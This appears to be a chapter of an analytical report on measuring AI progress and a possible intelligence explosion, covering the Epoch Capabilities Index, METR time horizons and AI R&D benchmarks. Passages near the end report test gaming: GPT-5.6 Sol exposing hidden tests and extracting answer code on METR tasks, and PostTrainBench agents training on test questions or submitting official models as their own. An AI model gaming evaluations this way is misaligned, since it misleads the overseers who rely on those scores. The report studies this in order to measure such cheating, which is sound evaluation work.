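Progress seems to speed up in every row largely because of which models are in the table. The first rate combines a nearly flat year with a much steeper one. In an earlier edition of the scores, Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, was only one point above GPT-4. That edition also put o1 at 140.8, which would raise the second rate from 12 points a year to 14.

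Epoch's own estimates, which use all the models that set a new record, show that the frontier sped up in 2024 and then advanced at a roughly constant rate. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the frontier rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

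Ho and colleagues found the same break. One unit on their scale equals about 24 points on the index. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7.

They attribute the faster progress mainly to reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024. An observer can't tell from the index whether people or AI systems made that advance, and would need separate evidence about who is doing the research.

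Whether the points represent equal steps is also uncertain. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that this spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. He compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

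The amount of progress a higher score represents depends on the shape of the curve. Under the logistic formula, improving from 50 to 90 per cent on a benchmark represents roughly as much progress as improving from 90 to 99. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the first improvement would be more than four times as large as the second. Using many overlapping benchmarks makes the choice of curve matter less, because a model near the top of one test may be in the middle of another. But Ho and colleagues tried a version with straight lines, and it fitted the data about equally well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one shape over the other.

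Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues estimate that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about one unit and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only 0.6, yet many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later progress felt gradual because there were several notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they warn that their scores for early models are unreliable. A unit may also have meant something different in 2021.

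Lewis also questions the acceleration of 2024 because designers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can and can't do. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models are particularly strong. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore reflect faster progress in these overrepresented subjects.

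When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, the average pace usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also found that models scored only slightly higher on benchmarks whose results companies publicise than on those companies ignore, and the difference could have been due to chance. Both results suggest that no single test is distorting the trend, but dropping tests at random can't correct a bias that most of them share.

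A steady rise in the index can also accompany exponential growth in another measure of capability. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

### A test with invented models

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. Nobody knows the true capabilities of real models, so they created artificial data for which they knew the capabilities.

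In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years. Their capabilities rise in a straight line until the start of 2027, when the pace suddenly doubles. Thirty benchmarks also become harder over time, but at the original pace throughout. The researchers test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, discard scores very close to 0 or 100 per cent, and add random noise to make the data more realistic.

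The method then has to reconstruct the capabilities from the scores alone. A second program fits two connected straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities and chooses the date where they meet. It reports an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection took longer when only a quarter of the models accelerated, but noise had the largest effect on the delay. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average. Real scores are noisy, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that the leaderboard's rankings may not always reflect real differences in capability.

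The procedure took almost as long to detect a fourfold or eightfold acceleration as it did to detect a doubling. A three-month delay is more serious after a larger acceleration, because if progress is eight times faster, those three months contain two years of advances at the old pace.

When the researchers simulated steady progress, the procedure still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

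Suppose a real acceleration occurs in 5 of every 100 periods and the method always catches it. At its average false-alarm rate, the method would also raise about 36 alarms in the other 95 periods, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The simulations were also simpler than a real intelligence explosion would be. Every simulated model had a single capability, so the test did not cover an acceleration confined to AI research. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work, notes that real accelerations might build gradually, whereas the simulated ones began on a single date.

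The simulations also assumed a regular supply of new models that anyone could test. A company whose AI systems were rapidly improving one another might keep the best ones to itself, so the index would show nothing unusual until a release. Even after its release, a model that answered almost everything correctly would have no score until someone wrote harder tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable.

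## METR's time horizon, one measure with different values in different domains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, hours have a meaning outside the measure. The best models' horizons have doubled every few months, and METR's chart of them is one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

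### From timed work to a horizon

METR first times people working as fast as they can on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes them about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that suits times differing by large factors.

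The AI model then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

If the task length equals the model's horizon, the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. This is the same logistic function that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch has to infer the difficulty of benchmarks from AI models' scores, whereas METR's task lengths are based on how long the tasks take people.

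In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply that the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. The curve through them predicts success on about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

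This curve is shallow. If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Success therefore depends heavily on which task a model gets, as well as on how long the task is. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

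The horizon describes how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work without help. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

### What hours can and can't measure

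Measuring ability in hours gives the scale a real-world meaning, since an employer can compare a model's horizon with the length of the jobs they need done. Horizons also permit ratios, which Stevens's classification rules out for most test scores, because twelve hours is twice six hours in any unit of time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, perhaps because AI systems struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

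*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that the time humans take is a flawed measure of a problem's difficulty. One of the tasks, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Another day-long job might be hard for quite different reasons, or merely tedious. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand, for example, takes a person a long time, but a computer can do it almost instantly.

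The objection is strongest when someone applies the horizon to work unlike METR's tasks. Within METR's suite, the time a task takes humans predicts whether models succeed at it. But a ratio scale for task length doesn't necessarily measure capability on a ratio scale, because going from one hour to two may require a larger or smaller improvement than going from 100 hours to 200.

If a model learned to notice and repair its own mistakes so well that its success rate no longer fell with task length, its 50 per cent horizon would be infinite. Measured horizons would rise steeply as models approached that point, even if each improvement took as much research as the one before.

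### Values and doubling times

METR has revised its estimates several times. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and on 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October. The January values, from METR (2026), predate the correction.

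| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before the correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before the correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before the correction |
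| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | Corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | Corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | Above the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – | New suite, November 2026 |

The last row comes from the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. The value for Astra is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* by Faisal (2026), who took it from The Information, a technology news site.

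The pace depends on the period and the suite. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, first suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 17-fold |
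| Data file of October 2026, corrected | 129 days | 7-fold |
| New suite, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Every row except the last two predates the correction. The enlarged suite lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, although the models themselves hadn't changed. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, without a rigid rule for selecting them.

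Most errors in the human times affect the horizon values more than the trend. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, for example, the doubling time is still correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

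An error that grows with task length would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, doubling every four months. If METR had given its longest tasks to its fastest testers, and typical testers would have needed 16 hours for them, the horizon really doubled every three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

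The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that horizons were recently growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

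### Steady points and multiplying hours

Exponential growth in the horizon looks much more dramatic than the steady rise of the ECI, but each doubling has gone with a gain of only about five ECI points. Naam applies this rule to the 80 per cent horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch estimates, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's corrected figure for the 50 per cent horizon. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That implies a doubling every 3.7 months, close to the figure in METR's November update.

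The table follows an invented frontier model that gains 15 index points every year, with one doubling of the horizon for every five points.

| Year | ECI | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3 | – | – |
| 1 | 165 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 180 | 192 | 168 | 3 |
| 3 | 195 | 1,536 | 1,344 | 3 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours but keeps a constant pace when measured in points or doublings. Under Tadepalli's definition, this growth isn't an explosion on the horizon scale.

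A shorter doubling time would be better evidence, and it would appear on both scales. If the horizon began to double every month instead of every four months, the index would gain 60 points a year instead of 15, as long as the five-point rule held. Both measures show faster progress from about 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies have trained their models hardest. It found no acceleration on a newer version of WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

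The five-point rule may not hold for every model. In May 2026, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview topped METR's chart but stayed close to the existing trend on the ECI. A model can gain many hours of time horizon on software tasks without improving as much on everything else the index covers.

### Software, driving and judgement

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, but the time horizons themselves differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

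If horizons double every four months, a domain with horizons a hundred times shorter is more than two years behind. A single horizon therefore cannot describe what a model can do across domains. A single doubling time could still describe how fast AI is improving if horizons in all domains grew at about the same rate. An intelligence explosion that began in AI R&D might change that, because the horizon for research could grow faster than the others.

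Time horizons vary even within programming. In April 2026, when the best models' measured horizons were about half a day, METR reported that AI agents had completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Horizon estimates based on WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's but doubled at a similar rate, about every five months.

Work that requires judgement is harder to place on the scale. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes a person some number of hours, but the models may have failed because they chose poor ideas, and being able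 to work for longer wouldn't fix that.

The suite's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. METR itself says that AI performance drops substantially when work is scored by people judging the whole result rather than by automatic checks.

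Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for vague instructions and faulty tools. The five-point rule would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might finish the same task up to ten times faster. If insiders are ten times faster, 16 minutes of their work could take a newcomer more than two and a half hours, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink to a factor of about three.

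OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

### Half the time or four times in five

Marcus argues that 50 per cent is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. He is right that few people would hand important work to an assistant who fails half the time. The right bar for AI research is less clear because it depends on the task. If a program can easily check the results, a company can discard the failures, so a 50 per cent success rate may be very useful. But even 80 per cent is too low when a mistake can ruin an expensive training run without anyone noticing.

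The required success rate can also determine whether a new model seems to be an advance. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50 per cent horizon in December 2025, but its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

Time horizons are harder to measure at higher success rates. The curve for Opus 4.5 would cross 99 per cent at tasks of about seven seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

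### Above 16 hours

To locate a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above that length unreliable, and had already described the suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report (METR 2026).

Suppose all five tasks take 20 hours, and a model's horizon depends on them alone. With the slope implied by Opus 4.5's results, a model that completes two tasks has a horizon of 10 hours, and one that completes three has a horizon of 40. The actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which makes it less sensitive to a single result, but the range for Opus 4.6 still runs from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure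 AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June by cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one case Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

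Depending on how METR treated these attempts, Sol's horizon was from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. If horizons double every four months, the lower figure puts Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, and the higher one puts it about a year and a half ahead. METR considered neither figure reliable, but still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

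Neither way of counting is obviously right for monitoring. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the task, but might have been able to do it without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in prompts could look like a change in capability.

METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone. In September, it used five separate tasks to judge how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI R&D (METR, 2026). This avoids depending entirely on one faulty scale, but someone has to decide what to conclude when the five results disagree.

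### Keeping up with fast progress

Running the tests on a new model typically takes METR at least one or two weeks, and building harder tests takes much longer. Nearly ten months passed between the January 2026 test suite and the November one. Horizons that double every four months grow about sixfold in that time. If they doubled every month, they would grow about a thousandfold.

Like the ECI, the public chart leaves out models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did cover internal models, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

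A monitor could use the 80 per cent horizon for longer than the 50 per cent horizon, because it takes longer to exceed the range of the tasks. On Naam's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon, switching would let the monitor keep measuring for a little over three more doublings, or about 13 months at the usual pace.

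Switching to 80 per cent would gain much less time in an intelligence explosion. Suppose three years of progress, or nine doublings, arrived in four months. The horizon would double about every 13 days, so the switch would gain about six weeks. A model that started with a horizon of one work week would reach 23 work weeks after two months and about ten working years after four. If a person started a 23-week task on the first day so that METR could time it, they would still be working on it when the model's horizon reached that length. METR would have to estimate the lengths of such tasks, as it did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite.

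## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply to Chollet that even if intelligence has no scale, the feedback loop needs only skill at AI R&D, which is the kind of self-amplifying capacity that Chalmers substituted for intelligence. On this view, anyone monitoring for an explosion should test how well AI systems do AI research and ignore most other abilities.

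### From programming to research

Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI R&D before most other work. Nearly all AI R&D happens on computers, and many of its results are easy to score. Companies already have detailed records of how their own staff do it, and a company that automates it gains a large lead over its rivals. Once a system matches the best researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of those researchers.

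Many researchers expect AI systems' research ability to grow out of programming. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first assist programmers, then work more independently, and eventually make discoveries. One scientist at a leading AI company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited didn't take part.

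Tests can examine whether skill at programming carries over to the rest of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four parts. The last column of the table shows roughly how well existing tests cover each one.

| Part of AI R&D | What it involves | Coverage by current tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Proposing hypotheses and deciding which to pursue | Poor, because the examiner usually sets the goal |
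| Designing experiments | Writing and debugging code, collecting data | Good, especially for the code |
| Running experiments | Spreading work over many machines, watching for faults | Mostly at small scale |
| Interpreting results | Finding patterns, deciding what they mean and what to try next | Mostly indirect, through the final score |

The gaps matter because the slowest part of research limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week on each of the four parts, and AI makes designing and running experiments ten times faster. The same work then takes 22 hours instead of 40, so research goes less than twice as fast, even though a test covering only those two parts would show a tenfold improvement.

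### A ranking that depended on the time limit

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, tested AI agents and human experts on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

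The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time. Those models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The reversal is still instructive, because it shows that whether people or AI systems did better on the same seven AI research problems depended on the time limit.

The time limit could also affect the measured pace of progress. A new model might do much better than its predecessor on two-hour attempts but hardly any better on 32-hour ones. Longer limits are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since research projects usually last weeks or months, but they are also more expensive to test.

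### Training small models in ten hours

A newer test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), has agents carry out post-training, the part of an AI company's work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks and ten hours on a single powerful chip. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find data online, choose a training method, write the code and debug it. The trained model is then tested on the target benchmark. There are 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

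In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest weighted average, 23.2 per cent. The base models scored 7.5 per cent before any post-training, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1 per cent. The figures in the next table come from *TrainExplorer* (2026) and Rank and colleagues' original paper, and include scores published in November for newer agents.

| Target skill | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Makers' own versions |
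|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions in other programs | 1.5 | 94.4 | 47.1 | 9.7 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 76.3 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 25.2 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 29.2 |
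| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 51.1 |

Agents have improved a lot since March, but comparing them with the base models makes their results look better than they are, because base models often fail by not answering in the required format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples instead of training them, their average score rose to 18.1. The best agent in March scored only five points higher than that after ten hours of work, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18 points higher.

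The comparison with the makers' versions also needs care. Google's official version of one base model scores 67 per cent at calling functions, and an agent trained the same base model to score 89 per cent. But Google wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent trained it for a single benchmark. The makers also had expert teams and far more computing power than the agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol leads this group largely because of its result on function calling. The average gives more weight to targets on which official post-training gained fewer points, so function calling counts for only about 7 per cent of the total. If we drop it and keep the other weights in proportion, Kimi K3 scores about 34, while Sol and Opus 4.8 both score about 32. The ranking of agents at one stage of AI development therefore depends on how much weight we give a single skill.

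The harness matters here as it did for ARC-AGI-3. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 per cent with OpenAI's harness and 7.7 per cent with an open-source one, which was hardly better than doing nothing. In November, *TrainExplorer* described a harness that raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7 to 39.0, above Sol's result with OpenAI's harness.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether progress is accelerating. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 17.1, 23.2, 28.6 and 32.9, so each release gained slightly less than the one before. But three runs of Opus 4.5 had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences between those gains. The releases were also unevenly spaced, and nobody knows whether gaining a point near 30 takes as much work as gaining one near 20.

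Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting the official model as their own. An AI judge looks for such cheating, and any run it catches receives the base model's score. If the judge misses a case, the average will overstate the agents' skill.

### Faster code and stubborn bugs

Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Speed has natural units, so it makes sense to say that the second result is 17 times the first, or that the speed-up doubled about every 2.7 months.

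The improvement can look large or small depending on whether it is measured as a speedup or in hours saved. Suppose the original program took 52 hours. The version from May 2025 would take about 17 hours and the one from April 2026 would take one. The later version is about 17 times as fast as the earlier one, but it saves only 16 more hours, after the earlier one had already saved 35. A company that wants to run as many experiments as possible would care about the speedup, while one that runs the program only once would care about the hours saved.

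A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original program was at least 52 times slower than it needed to be. Engineers at AI companies have already tuned their most expensive training programs, so an AI system probably couldn't speed those up nearly as much. The results are good evidence that the models have become better at optimising code, but the size of the speed-up doesn't measure how much faster they make AI research.

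AI systems do less impressively on OpenAI's research-debugging tasks, some of which GPT-6 still fails. This may be because debugging gives an agent less feedback than speeding up a program does. If a change makes a program run 5 per cent faster, the agent can see that it is on the right track. But ten wrong guesses about a bug may leave the results exactly as bad as before, and the agent has to decide where to look next without a score to guide it.

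### Two research questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested all four parts of research together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The agent tried to answer the question and write its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

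The AI agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two research problems. One was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to build an alarm that warns users when a certain kind of model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and extra computing power for experiments.

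The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

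The agents ran into trouble when they had to test and revise those hypotheses. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents relied heavily on small or artificial datasets.

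The agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewer they had set up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software to check whether the original harness had caused the failures. Sol found a more realistic dataset but repeated most of the other failures. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

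Two papers are a small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30 per cent chance of acceptance for each paper. If that was right, both papers would be rejected about half the time, so two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. The content of the reviews is stronger evidence. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and similar faults appeared in all five runs, including two pilots.

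The study also did not test how a person would do with the same question and six days, and many good researchers might have failed too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check their interpretation.

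The models Kirgis and colleagues tested are no longer the best, and the results may not apply to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after the study. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. That restriction may be sensible for safety, but it means that outside tests can underestimate the abilities available to a company's own researchers.

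### Why an automatic score helps

Agents have done best on research tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. Both tasks had a fixed measure of success. The models failed the two NeurIPS questions and the evaluation-design task in METR's November update, none of which had such a measure.

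One likely reason is that fast checking makes judgement less necessary. Suppose that one idea in 50 works. An agent that picks 100 ideas at random and tests them automatically has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If a human expert has to assess each idea and has time for only two, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

Developers can also train models on tasks that a computer can grade. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many practice tasks like those in PostTrainBench and to train models on records of agents attempting them. A higher PostTrainBench score after this training could mean that the model has become a better researcher in general, or only that it has become better at short post-training jobs.

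But the tests differ in more than scoring. The NeurIPS questions took days instead of hours, and the graders applied the standard of a leading conference. PostTrainBench scores creative writing automatically, with another AI model as the judge, yet agents still fall far short of the makers' versions on that task.

The agents' poor judgement shows up in PostTrainBench too. *TrainExplorer* reports that Anthropic's agent software usually kept refining its first training strategy and switched to a different one only 9.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 37.5 per cent with the TrainExplorer harness, which supplies methods from more than 300 research papers and changes one thing at a time so that the agent can see what helped. In a trial with one base model, removing the harness's step that lists strategies lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5. Weak judgement therefore lowers scores even when a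 computer does the scoring, and better software can partly compensate for it.

Some researchers have tried to score open-ended work through peer review. The AI system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This shows that such a system can sometimes write a passable workshop paper, but writing papers with AI is cheap, and a developer could submit many and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

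How much this matters for an explosion depends on where AI progress comes from. If most of it comes from improving known measures, such as the cost of training or the score on a coding test, the agents' present strengths may be enough to speed it up considerably. If it depends on occasional new ideas, such as the reasoning models that seem to have sped up progress in 2024, the agents' weak judgement could hold it back. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work is of each kind. I suspect both matter. If so, anyone who tracked only the automatically scored tests would expect an explosion too early.

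### Whether research taste can be tested

Researchers call the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing "taste". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that tested part of this ability using questions with known answers. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their AI system combined a tool for finding related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on about 6,000 other pairs.

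On ideas about language processing, the system chose correctly 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts. On the full set of questions, it chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. Models without the special training, including o3, did no better than guessing.

The experts did no better than a coin toss, so beating them was less of an achievement than it sounds. A short description may rarely contain enough information to predict the result, or the experts may have needed more time or more familiar topics. Researchers at a company would also know which similar ideas had already failed there.

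A modest advantage in picking ideas could still be valuable. Suppose a company has 100 pairs of ideas and enough computing power to test only one from each pair. If it chose by tossing a coin, it would test the better idea about 50 times. If it chose with 64 per cent accuracy, it would do so about 64 times, which is 28 per cent more often with the same computing power. This kind of research taste can therefore be measured by the computing it saves, without any scale of intelligence.

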